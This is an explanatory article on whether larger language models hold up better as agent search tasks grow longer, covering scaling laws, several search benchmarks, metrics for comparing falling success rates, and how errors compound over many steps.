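# Model size and the performance of LLM agents as tasks require more search

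## Model size, scaling laws and agents that search

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that predicts text. An LLM agent is an LLM that works in a loop, choosing an action such as a web search or a click on a link, reading the result, and choosing again. Larger models usually score higher than smaller ones on text benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions researchers use to compare models. Since 2020, researchers have also had formulas, called scaling laws, for how fast a model's predictions improve with size. It is less clear how much size helps an agent that has to search, or whether it helps more when the target is behind more pages or among more options. This matters in practice because a large model costs more per step than a small one, and a long search has many steps.

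### Parameters, pretraining and loss

A model's size is its count of parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside the network that training adjusts. A "70B" model has 70 billion parameters. Mixture-of-experts models have a large total size and a smaller active size, because they send each piece of text through only part of the network.

Pretraining is the first stage of training. The model processes an enormous body of text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Loss measures how far the predictions fall short, so lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first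 three words, and the loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". A probability of 0.25 gives 1.39, and 0.5 gives 0.69. The overall loss is the average over all positions, which some researchers call log-perplexity.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, with enough data, loss fell as a power of model size. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%. They also concluded that a developer with more computing power should use most of it for a bigger model and little of it for more text. Developers followed this advice with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion. Both were trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

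Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that this was a mistake. They trained more than 400 models, the largest of them with about 16 billion parameters, and found that size and data should grow in equal proportion. Part of the disagreement came from a technical choice: the 2020 experiments used one training schedule for every model, which made training on less data look worse than it had to. Hoffmann and colleagues summed up their results in a formula that is still the standard form of the pretraining scaling law:

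L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The term A/N^a is the penalty for having a finite model, and it is the only term that a bigger model reduces. The constant A sets how large the penalty is, and the exponent a sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^b is the matching penalty for training on a finite amount of text.

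The constants in the 2022 paper were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from one of its charts and found that the published curve fitted them badly, because the fitting program had stopped too early and rounding had made the fit worse. Their fit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. The table applies the formula with these constants to Gopher, to the Chinchilla model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their law, and to a hypothetical 7B model with Chinchilla's training data.

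| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Imaginary small model | 7 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.182 | 0.075 | 2.074 |

Gopher and Chinchilla cost about the same to train. Gopher is four times larger and comes out worse, since its small gain on the size penalty does not make up for the text it never read. The real models bore this out: Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tests. (The Gopher and Chinchilla rows are extrapolations, as the fit rests on models of 16 billion parameters or fewer.)

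The last two rows use the same data and differ only in model size. Having ten times the parameters lowers the loss by 0.1, which means the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token rises by about a tenth in relative terms. The scaling law doesn't predict how much this modest gain per token improves results after fifty decisions in a row.

The corrected fit also supports a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. This ratio minimises loss for a fixed training budget but does not account for the cost of running the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now train small models on far more tokens than the rule suggests, because small models are cheap to run. Parameter count alone is therefore a poor guide to how much training a model has had.

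### From predictor to agent

A pretrained model can only continue text until post-training makes it useful. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. An agent also needs a harness, the software that shows the model its surroundings and carries out its actions. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an LLM agent as the model and harness together. Measurements of an agent's performance therefore always reflect both.

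Suppose someone asks an agent where the engineer who designed a small town's footbridge went to university. The harness gives the model the question and descriptions of two tools, one for searching and one for opening links. The model writes a search for the town, and the harness runs it and adds the town's page to the model's text. The page has sixty links and no mention of an engineer. The model picks the link to a page on local bridges, which names the firm that built the footbridge. The firm's page lists a dozen engineers with their projects, and the right engineer's page names the university. The model reads four pages if it makes every choice correctly. Opening the page of the firm's parent company by mistake adds at least two steps, one to get there and one to return, and the model has to recognise the dead end before going back. The loop ends when the model answers or uses up its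 interaction budget, the maximum number of actions the harness allows.

Size could help in several ways. A larger model might have learned about this engineer during pretraining and could answer from stored knowledge, meaning facts it can recall without opening a page. If it hasn't, it might still be better at guessing which kind of page names a designer. It might also make fewer mistakes, such as misreading pages or reopening old ones.

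A smaller model can help offset these disadvantages with more test-time compute, which is the computation used while solving a task, whether for reasoning before each action, extra steps or repeated attempts. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that running a model with N parameters takes roughly 2N arithmetic operations per token, so a 7B model can process about ten tokens with the computation a 70B model uses for one. An experiment that gives both models the same number of steps is a fair test of the effect of size, but it is a poor guide to which model to buy because the larger one gets about ten times the computation.

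### Three questions about size and search

Does the success rate of larger models fall more slowly as search range grows? Search range is how much of an environment an agent must examine to solve a task, and researchers measure it in several ways, including path length and number of candidates. Almost any model will complete fewer tasks when the answer is ten pages away than when it is one page away. Suppose a small model's success rate, the share of tasks it completes, drops from 70% to 40% over that distance. If a large model's rate drops from 90% to 60%, its lead stays at 20 percentage points. If the large model's rate drops only to 75%, its lead grows to 35 points, and the case for paying for it gets stronger as tasks require more search.

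If the large model does hold up better, it may be because it knows more or because it searches better. The success rate cannot distinguish these explanations, since both lead to the same correct answer in the footbridge example. The difference matters when the agent works in a new setting. Skill at searching should carry over, but stored knowledge does not help with a company's private files or with events after the end of training, and elsewhere a good search tool may replace much of that knowledge. To separate the two, researchers can remove the tools and test what the model answers from memory, or build artificial environments that no model can have read about.

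Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the best reason to expect that laws fitted to text might predict either of these things. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. If so, lower loss should improve search along with everything else. Raschka also finds it striking how well loss still tracks the performance people notice in use, even though it measures prediction and not success at tasks.

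Guo and colleagues are more doubtful, arguing that success on a long task depends on the whole chain of observing, choosing and recovering from errors, and that bigger models bring shrinking returns. Their main example is Meta's Llama 3.1 family of models. Going from the 70B to the 405B version took more than four times the training compute (30.84 million GPU hours against 7.0 million) and added 2.6 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This is weaker evidence about agents than it appears, because both are text benchmarks on which good models already score near the top, so even a large difference in ability would change the scores little. Guo and colleagues also note that small errors can compound over many steps. By the same logic, a small improvement per step could add up to a large one over a long search.

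### Why size, capability and release date must be kept apart

People often say "bigger model" when they mean "better model" or "newer model", even though a larger model can be weaker than a smaller one, as Gopher is compared with Chinchilla.

Post-training can also change a model's abilities while its pretraining stays much the same. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about equal, but they scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) uses the same OpenAI data to show that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. It concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that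 period must have come from post-training and the move to reasoning models. The loss figures are imperfect because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens over that period and may not have corrected for the change, but growth in model size still explains little of the progress.

Newer models improve on older ones even with the same amount of training computation. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of the public training data and public model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times more efficient over the period, and better designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. The experiments used very little computation (Gopher took more than 50,000 times as much), so the exact factors may not hold for large models. But it is hard to doubt that training became more efficient, so a comparison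 between an old small model and a new large one mixes the effect of size with several years of better data.

It is hard to correct for size when comparing the leading models, because the leading laboratories rarely publish it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies on what they disclose, including the basic properties of their models. The average score was 40 out of 100, which Stanford (2025) described as a marked decline from the year before. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported a leak that put the model at 10 trillion parameters (*OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布*), but a rumoured figure is too unreliable for anyone outside the company to use in a scaling curve.

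The cleanest evidence on the effect of size comes from open-weight families, in which a developer trains models of several sizes at about the same time and in a similar way, then publishes their parameters. Models in a family share a release date, have similar data and post-training, and have parameter counts that anyone can check. However, if all the models are trained on the same amount of text, the smallest gets far more training per parameter than the largest. The families also stop at a few hundred billion parameters.

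This limits what anyone can conclude about the strongest models of late 2026. A trend that holds from 7 billion to 400 billion parameters may continue, flatten or steepen beyond that, and heavy reinforcement learning on agent tasks could change it at any size. Suppose GPT-6.2 Astra turns out to search much further than GPT-5.2. Its pretraining loss is far lower, but that could come from more parameters, more or better data, or better training methods, and its post-training will have changed as well. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The data behind those figures include each model's date and loss but not its size.

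Published loss figures might eventually serve as a partial substitute for model size. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling paper and now chief science officer at Anthropic, released the company's loss curve in December 2026. But Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning altogether, the stage at which developers can train a model to act. Outsiders also can't easily compare companies' curves, because OpenAI measured its loss on its own code, and both the test data and the way a model splits text into tokens affect the number. For now, claims about how size affects search in the strongest models are extrapolations from smaller and more open models.

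## How search range and the fall in success are measured

To test whether larger models' success rates fall less as tasks require more search, researchers must choose what to increase from one task to the next and how to compare two falling success rates. Either choice can change the conclusion.

### Five ways to lengthen a search

To answer the footbridge question, an agent followed three links from the town's page to the engineer's. The table lists five ways to make the question require more search.

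| What increases | Change to the footbridge question |
|---|---|
| Shortest path | The engineer's page is eight links from the town's page |
| Candidates per clue | The firm's page lists 400 engineers, not a dozen |
| Clues to satisfy together | The question leaves out the footbridge and describes the engineer by birthplace, employer and a prize |
| Items to collect | The question asks where every engineer at the firm studied |
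| Misleading options | Several engineers at the firm designed footbridges in towns with similar names |

Some researchers use the time people need to solve a task instead, which measures how hard it is without showing why.

### Why path length can mislead

Path length is the easiest of the five to count. For two Wikipedia pages, it is the smallest number of links that connects them. In question answering, it is the number of facts the agent has to look up one after another, called hops.

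Wu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox*, argue that hop count confuses the number of steps with the number of options at each step. In one of their examples, the agent has to find the profession of the grandfather of the husband of the first woman to win a Nobel Prize. This takes at least four hops, but each has only one possible answer, so the agent never has to choose between routes. A two-hop question can be much harder if thousands of candidates fit the first hop. Song and Liu, in *Demystifying Deep Search*, tested agents on questions that give no hints about the route. The questions averaged 2.85 hops, but the best system answered only 56.0% correctly on its first attempt.

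The most direct test comes from Tang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SciExplore*, a benchmark of scientific research tasks. For 39 of the tasks, experts started from an entry in a scientific database and replaced its name with descriptions of related entries, then replaced the names in those descriptions too. An agent has to work back through two to six hops. The table shows the share of correct answers at each length. (The question counts are worked out from the published percentages.)

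| Hops | Questions | Average of 13 AI systems | Tongyi-DeepResearch | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 27% | 44% | 67% |
| 3 | 10 | 26% | 50% | 60% |
| 4 | 8 | 13% | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 8 | 20% | 63% | 38% |
| 6 | 4 | 17% | 25% | 25% |

Human accuracy fell with each added hop, but extra hops did not reliably lower the AI systems' accuracy. Tongyi-DeepResearch, a 30B agent with 3B active parameters, did best on five-hop questions. Tang and colleagues conclude that the number of hops does not correlate with difficulty for AI systems, but 39 questions are too few to support that. A single answer moves a six-hop score by 25 points, and the systems' average accuracy is still lower at four to six hops than at two or three. Seven of the 13 systems also had no search tool, so their scores don't measure how well they search.

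Their explanation is still plausible. People narrow a database filter by filter, while a model often guesses the answer from stored knowledge and searches to confirm it. One question gives a compound's chemical formula and a reaction that produces it, then asks for the length of the mouse enzyme that catalyses the reaction. The model recognised the compound and named the enzyme from memory, so it only had to look up the length. This complicates comparisons of model size, because a large model that knows more may need less searching than a small one on the same question.

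In *FORT-Searcher*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) identify four shortcuts: stored knowledge, a clue so specific that it nearly gives the answer away, a page that confirms several clues at once, and a name or number in the question that the agent can search for directly. They define difficulty by the route to the answer that takes the least searching, including routes the question's author never intended. A question designed to take ten hops has a difficulty of one if a single search confirms enough clues to rule out every other answer.

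The number of searches an agent makes only partly measures how much search a task requires. On OpenSeeker, a public set of search questions, Deng and colleagues found that successful runs took about 50 retrieval calls, but the correct answer first appeared after an average of only 2.5 rounds. An agent can make several calls in one round. Many of the later calls probably went into checking the answer or following detours. In 20% of the successful runs, the model gave the answer before it appeared in any retrieved page.

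### More candidates and more clues

Wu and colleagues give a simple formula for searches in which the number of candidates is what matters. If k of N candidates are targets and the agent can check T of them at random, it finds all the targets with probability of roughly

(T/N)^k

when N is large and k is small. An agent that can check 100 of 1,000 candidates finds a single target 10% of the time and a pair of targets 1% of the time. Without a limit on checks, finding one target takes (N + 1)/2 checks on average, or about half the list.

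Most clues in a web search help the search engine narrow the results, so an agent rarely has to test every candidate. If a question asks for a piano ballad that the singer Jay Chou released in 2003, the agent can search for that description. Wu and colleagues prevent this by replacing the description with a hash, a code that a fixed formula computes from an item's name. The agent can instantly check any name against the code, but searching for the code finds nothing, so it has to list the candidates and test them all.

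GPT-5 solved 47.5% of the Medium tasks, which involve seven separate lists, in at least one of four attempts. It solved 20.0% of the Extra Hard tasks, where the agent must also look up a detail for every item on seven lists. Success did not always fall from one level to the next. Gemini-3-Pro solved 30.0% of the Medium tasks but 36.7% of the Hard ones, which require such a detail for the items on one list.

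Hashes give precise control but make for an odd kind of search, in which understanding the subject is useless. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LoHoSearch*, keep meaningful clues and control how many candidates fit each one. They built a knowledge graph, a network of things and the connections between them, from English Wikipedia. Each of its 7.62 million pages is an entity, and its 265 million links are the connections. If the page of entity A links to the page of entity B, the search space of that relation is

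S(A → B) = {e : type(e) = type(A), and e links to B}

The search space is every entity of the same type as A whose page links to B. Suppose A is the footbridge's engineer and B is the firm. Twelve people, thirty bridges and one town have pages that link to the firm's page. The engineer is a person, so the search space contains only the twelve people. A clue about the engineer's university might leave 900 people, and one about a home town might leave 40. If any two of these three clues leave several people but all three leave one, the question has a unique answer and the agent needs every clue to find it.

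About half of the benchmark's 544 questions follow this pattern, which Zhao and colleagues call a tree. Three clues link the answer to three other entities, which are also unnamed and are each described by one or two further clues. Every relation must have a search space of more than three, and the entities must be obscure, with few links from other pages. The other questions use a denser graph of up to ten entities, in which some links form loops, so an agent cannot solve one part and move on to the next.

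A language model turned each structure into a question with deliberately vague descriptions, and search tests filtered out descriptions that gave too much away. Zhao and colleagues then discarded questions if agents found a second valid answer or if an agent running on DeepSeek-V3.2 solved them repeatedly. Human reviewers checked the remaining questions and confirmed that the answer was unique for 70.8% of them. For the others, they found no alternative answer but could not rule one out.

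DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 10.02% on LoHoSearch, compared with 58.84% on BrowseComp, OpenAI's set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find and easy to check. Its correct runs averaged 61 tool calls on LoHoSearch and 35 on BrowseComp, with medians of 59 and 26. These figures leave out failed runs, so they may well understate how much search a typical question needs. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the eleven models tested on LoHoSearch, at 34.74%.

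The fall cannot be attributed entirely to larger search spaces. The entities are also more obscure than BrowseComp's, and the filter removed questions that a close relative of DeepSeek-V4-Flash could answer, which may have made the benchmark especially hard for that model family. A comparison within the benchmark avoids some of these problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 11.89% of the tree questions and 8.01% of the graph questions. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the links that connect a graph's parts, though the graphs also contain more entities, with an average of 10.0 compared with 7.9 for the trees.

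Zhao and colleagues also tested context management, which is what the harness does when an agent's text nears the limit of what the model can take in. The best method discarded all earlier tool calls, restarted the search from the original question and checked every condition before accepting an answer. It raised the score by 14.0 points on BrowseComp, to 72.87%, but by only 6.8 points on LoHoSearch, to 16.82%. They conclude that existing methods have fundamental limits on longer searches. Repeated attempts helped more. In a separate test, the share of questions with at least one correct answer rose from 9.3% with one attempt to 38.3% with sixteen.

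The number of clues is a riskier measure than the number of candidates. *Table-as-Search* (2026) sorts questions from BrowseComp-ZH, a Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp, into five difficulty levels by counting the clues in each. An extra clue gives the agent more to check, but also another place to start searching, and by Deng and colleagues' definition it can never make the shortest route longer. The LoHoSearch trees avoid this problem because all three main clues are needed to identify a unique answer.

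### More decisions and more decoys

LoHoSearch covers one or two models from most developers, so it cannot separate the effect of size from other differences between developers. *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) is better for this because it tests eight models from the Qwen3.5 family. Its tasks are artificial planning problems. Stored knowledge helps little in them because the items are made up and the agent has to query their properties.

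In one task, the agent has to fill the empty slots in a 35-slot university timetable, choosing for each from a list of 25 courses. Most of the wrong courses break a rule for that slot, such as a price limit, and are easy to eliminate. Others, called decoys, satisfy the slot's rules but make it impossible to meet a rule for the whole timetable, such as a cap on total cost. An agent that picks a decoy may discover the mistake only much later, when it can't fill the remaining slots without breaking that rule.

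Yang and colleagues varied the two sources of difficulty separately, with 1 to 21 empty slots and 0 to 25 decoys. Without decoys, the number of steps rose roughly in line with the number of slots. With 15 slots, adding decoys lowered the scores of all three models they tested (4B, 9B and 27B). The full benchmark uses every combination of slots and decoys in six settings, for 324 tasks.

| Qwen3.5 model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Success rate | Average steps |
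|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 0.8 billion | 0.8 billion | 0.6% | 284 |
| 2B | 2 billion | 2 billion | 3.4% | 174 |
| 4B | 4 billion | 4 billion | 36.1% | 145 |
| 9B | 9 billion | 9 billion | 46.0% | 134 |
| 27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 74.7% | 175 |
| 35B-A3B | 35 billion | 3 billion | 69.1% | 165 |
| 122B-A10B | 122 billion | 10 billion | 75.0% | 156 |
| 397B-A17B | 397 billion | 17 billion | 84.9% | 234 |

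Within each architecture, every larger model did better. The 27B model, which uses all its parameters for every token, matched a mixture-of-experts model with more than four times as many total parameters. The smallest model took more steps than any other in the family but completed almost no tasks, so the extra steps did not make up for its mistakes.

Size predicts scores much less well across model families. GLM-4.7, with 358 billion parameters, scored 46.9%, about the same as the 9B Qwen model. Three successive MiniMax models, all with 229 billion parameters, scored 44.1%, 57.1% and 58.6%, so parameter count cannot explain the improvement.

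These averages show that larger Qwen models do better overall, but not whether their scores fall less as the search grows. The stronger models' scores fall as slots and decoys increase, while the 0.8B model's score barely falls because it is near zero under almost every setting.

### More items to collect

Some searches require collecting many facts rather than finding a single hidden answer. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has 200 tasks that each ask for a complete table. One asks for every concert on Taylor Swift's tours from January 2010 to May 2025, with dates, cities and venues, which makes a table of 533 rows. Human annotators took 2.3 hours and consulted 44 web pages per task on average, although the individual facts are not particularly hard to find.

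Success requires a perfect table, so one wrong, missing or extra entry fails the task. In 2025 the best AI system completed 5.1% of the tables, and people working alone completed 20% of a small sample. The English tables have about 940 cells on average. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each cell right 99.9% of the time would complete a table of that size 39% of the time. At 99% per cell, it would complete fewer than one in ten thousand.

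For this reason, researchers also report F1, a score that combines precision (how much of what the agent returned is right) and recall (how much of the right answer it returned). Wong and colleagues ran the model Kimi K2 128 times on each task. Its F1 over individual cells came close to 80 when they took the best run for each task, but it produced a perfect table for fewer than 20% of the tasks. Deng and colleagues list WideSearch scores of about 80 for several open-weight models from 2026. These are probably also F1 scores, not evidence of a sixteenfold rise in perfect tables.

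*Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026) scores finding the rows of a table separately from filling them in. The benchmark has 228 tables built from Korean sources. Its Item-F1 measures only whether the agent found the right rows, whereas the WideSearch score of the same name covers every cell. Row-F1 gives credit only for rows with every cell correct. GPT-5.5 found nearly all the rows (92.8 Item-F1) but often made mistakes within them (53.7 Row-F1), and it got 19.3% of the tables completely right.

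Jeong made the tables harder by adding columns and by using rows that combine two things, such as every province in each of two elections. GPT-5.5's Row-F1 fell from 58.9 on the easy tables to 48.1 on the hard ones, and GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 42.6 to 18.8. The number of rows made little difference. Average Row-F1 was 35.4 for tables of 8 to 15 rows, 31.2 for 16 to 30, and 35.0 for longer ones. Many of the longest tables cover sports seasons, which are easy to list systematically, so the number of items, like the number of hops, can be a misleading measure of search range.

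More searching was not associated with better results. Qwen3.6-35B made 66 tool calls per table, twice as many as GPT-5.5, but had one of the lowest Row-F1 scores, 16.2. Formatting problems caused much of the low score, since the model returned a readable table only 38.6% of the time.

### Four ways to compare a small and a large model

Suppose researchers have chosen a good measure of search range and tested two models at several levels. They can compare the success rates in at least four ways:

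- The gap in points is the large model's success rate minus the small model's.
- The ratio is the small model's success rate divided by the large model's.
- The log-odds gap is the difference between the models in ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds, or the number of successes per failure.
- The horizon length is the number of steps at which a model's success rate falls to a set level, usually 50%. Researchers compare the two models' horizons.

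An invented example shows how much the choice matters. A task consists of a chain of steps, and one wrong step fails it. The small model gets each step right with probability 0.95 and the large model with probability 0.99, however long the task is. Over n steps their success rates are 0.95^n and 0.99^n. (The table calculates the comparisons before rounding.)

| Steps | Small model | Large model | Gap in points | Ratio | Log-odds gap |
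|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 31 | 0.66 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 53 | 0.13 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 36 | 0.016 | 4.6 |

The gap in percentage points widens and then narrows. It peaks at 54 points after about 40 steps, so a reader looking only at this column would conclude that size matters most on tasks of medium length. The ratio of the small model's success rate to the large one's only falls, from two-thirds at 10 steps to about one-sixtieth at 100. By that measure, size matters more as tasks get longer, and the log-odds gap also widens with length. The horizons are about 13.5 steps for the small model and 69 for the large one, which suggests a fixed advantage, with the large model able to work about five times as far. All four descriptions are correct, and each model's ability at each step stays the same throughout.

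The gap in points is the most useful of these measures to a buyer because it gives the number of extra tasks completed per hundred. The ratio shows how far behind the small model has fallen, but it depends on whether one counts successes or failures. At 10 steps, the large model has 1.5 times as many successes, and the small one has 4.2 times as many failures. The log-odds gap is the sum of the logarithms of these two ratios, so it takes both into account.

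Changes in the log-odds gap depend on how the search gets longer. Suppose the number of candidates grows, as in the formula from Wu and colleagues with one target, and the budget lets the small model check 40 candidates and the large model 80. With 100 candidates they succeed 40% and 80% of the time, and with 1,000 candidates 4% and 8%. The gap falls from 40 points to 4, while the ratio stays at one half. The log-odds gap, which grew in the first example, shrinks from 1.8 to 0.7. If horizons are counted in candidates instead of steps, they still differ by a factor of two, since the models reach 50% at 80 and 160 candidates. But a horizon is only as reliable as the measure of range it uses, and finding one requires tests on both sides of the 50% mark.

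Whether context management helps less on longer searches also depends on how the gain is measured. In percentage points, the best method helped half as much on LoHoSearch as on BrowseComp. But it multiplied the LoHoSearch score by 1.68 and the BrowseComp score by only 1.24, and in log-odds the two gains were almost equal, at 0.60 and 0.63.

A result is more convincing when the measures agree, as they do for the two OpenAI models on Ko-WideSearch. From the easy to the hard tables, GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.4-mini grew from 16 points to 29. The ratio of the smaller model's score to the larger's fell from 0.72 to 0.39, and the log-odds gap (treating Row-F1 as a success rate) doubled from 0.7 to 1.4. The weaker model lost more on harder tables by all three measures, but the models come from different releases, so they differ in more than size.

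### Floor and ceiling effects

Differences in percentage points have to shrink when all models score near zero. This floor effect can make a weak model look robust. On the hash tasks, GPT-5's success rate fell by 27.5 points between Medium and Extra Hard, while Kimi-K2's fell by only 2.5 points, from 2.5% to zero.

Ratios are also unreliable for such data. The two smallest Qwen models on AgentCE-Bench solved 2 and 11 of the 324 tasks, a difference of only 2.8 percentage points but a ratio of more than five. If the smaller model had solved two more tasks by luck, the ratio would have been under three. Log-odds are just as unstable here, and they have no finite value for a model that solves nothing.

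The ranking of models can also become unreliable. On Ko-WideSearch, half of the twenty systems got fewer than 10% of the tables completely right. Solar-Open-2-preview scored higher than GPT-5.4-mini on that measure, 9.7% to 5.7%, but lower on Row-F1, 24.4 to 33.3. Jeong attributes this to Solar getting a few short tables perfect and doing badly on the rest.

The best results on BrowseComp are now above 90%, so ceiling effects leave little room for one strong model to beat another. The ceiling can also be lower than 100% if the answer key is incomplete. Wu and colleagues point out that in list tasks, a thorough agent loses marks for correct items that the human annotators missed.

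A ceiling on easy tasks can make a large model's advantage seem to grow with search range, and a floor on hard tasks can make it seem to shrink. Both happen in the invented example, where the two models score 95% and 99% at a single step, only 4 points apart. Tests at 1 and 10 steps would show the lead growing with task length, while tests at 50 and 100 steps would show it shrinking.

Researchers can reduce the problem by testing many levels of difficulty and relying on those where both models score well away from 0% and 100%. Partial credit, such as F1, also raises scores that would otherwise be near 0%, but it changes what the benchmark measures. For example, GPT-5.5 finds nearly every row on Ko-WideSearch, but four out of five of its tables fail to match the answer key.

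## How errors build up over many steps

Suppose someone gives the agent in the footbridge example a list of the four pages to open and tells it what to take from each. The agent no longer has to search, and stored knowledge no longer helps. A larger model could still do better because it makes fewer mistakes per page.

### The horizon formula

As in the invented example of two models, a model that gets each step right with probability p completes n steps with probability p^n. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s gives an equation for the horizon length H:

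p^H = s

Taking the logarithm of both sides gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), so

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

| Step accuracy | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14 steps | 2 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 105 steps |

When p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, 1 − p, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Raising accuracy from 90% to 91% adds less than one step to the horizon, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds about 35. Models with 99% and 99.9% accuracy score almost the same on a benchmark of single steps, but the more accurate model's horizon is about ten times as long.

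*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that slow progress on short benchmarks can hide fast progress on long tasks. The formula assumes that the model's accuracy is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and that the model never recovers from an error. Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk that included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". The formula supports both arguments because it makes failure almost certain on a long enough task, but also implies that small gains in accuracy let a model complete longer tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats the formula as a useful baseline that experiments have not confirmed as a law.

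### A long task with nothing to search for

To test whether size helps with execution alone, Sinha and colleagues built a task that supplies both the plan and the knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. In each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the result. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct answers are 88 and then 57.

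Sinha and colleagues gave 100 versions of the task to Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two 4B models got the first turn right almost every time. The larger models still completed more turns before making a mistake, and the gains did not seem to shrink as size increased. The researchers did not fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per family.

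Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. If its accuracy on each turn had stayed at 99%, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far, but that accuracy dropped as the task went on. Models were almost perfect at adding two numbers, and at looking up numbers when they had nothing else to do. Their accuracy fell slowly when they had to add a given number to their own running total, and fell further when they also had to look the number up. Smaller models made more formatting mistakes, which explains some of their disadvantage, but for most models these mistakes affected only about a tenth of answers.

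Sinha and colleagues found that repeated sampling did not make up for a model's smaller size. They had Gemma 3 12B answer each turn several times and took the most common answer. This helped only slightly, and the model was still less reliable than a larger one answering once.

This experiment is good evidence that larger models can do better on long tasks even when they have no advantage in knowledge or planning. It doesn't test search, because the model never chooses what to look up, reaches a dead end or decides whether it has enough information. In the footbridge example, the experiment's task corresponds to reading a page correctly and remembering its contents, but not to choosing among the sixty links.

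*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tests a task slightly closer to search, in which an agent follows a hidden chain by using a tool to inspect each point and learn where the next one is. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B both succeeded every time with two hops. With four hops, the smaller model succeeded 7% of the time and the larger one 100%. With eight hops, the rates were 13% and 87%. With sixteen hops, the smaller model did better, succeeding 33% of the time compared with 13% for the larger one. The published rates suggest only about 15 attempts per model at each length, so this reversal may be due to chance. The chain also has only one way forward, so the agent still doesn't choose between routes.

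### How earlier mistakes lead to later ones

The falling accuracy in the running-sum task could be due to the text getting longer with every turn, or to the model's own mistakes building up in it. Sinha and colleagues separated these two effects by replacing the model's earlier answers with artificial ones. They chose what share of those answers would be wrong and measured accuracy at turn 100.

When the history contains no errors, any drop in accuracy after the first turn must come from the history's length. Smaller models got worse as the history grew, larger ones held up better, and those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, stayed nearly perfect. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further, and more errors lowered it more. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. Greater size did not prevent it, even in the models that stayed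 nearly perfect over long histories without errors.

A possible reason is that pretraining teaches a model to continue text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a page of wrong answers may be another wrong answer. Larger models are better at picking up patterns from the text they are given, which helps when a prompt contains good examples but hurts when it contains the model's own mistakes.

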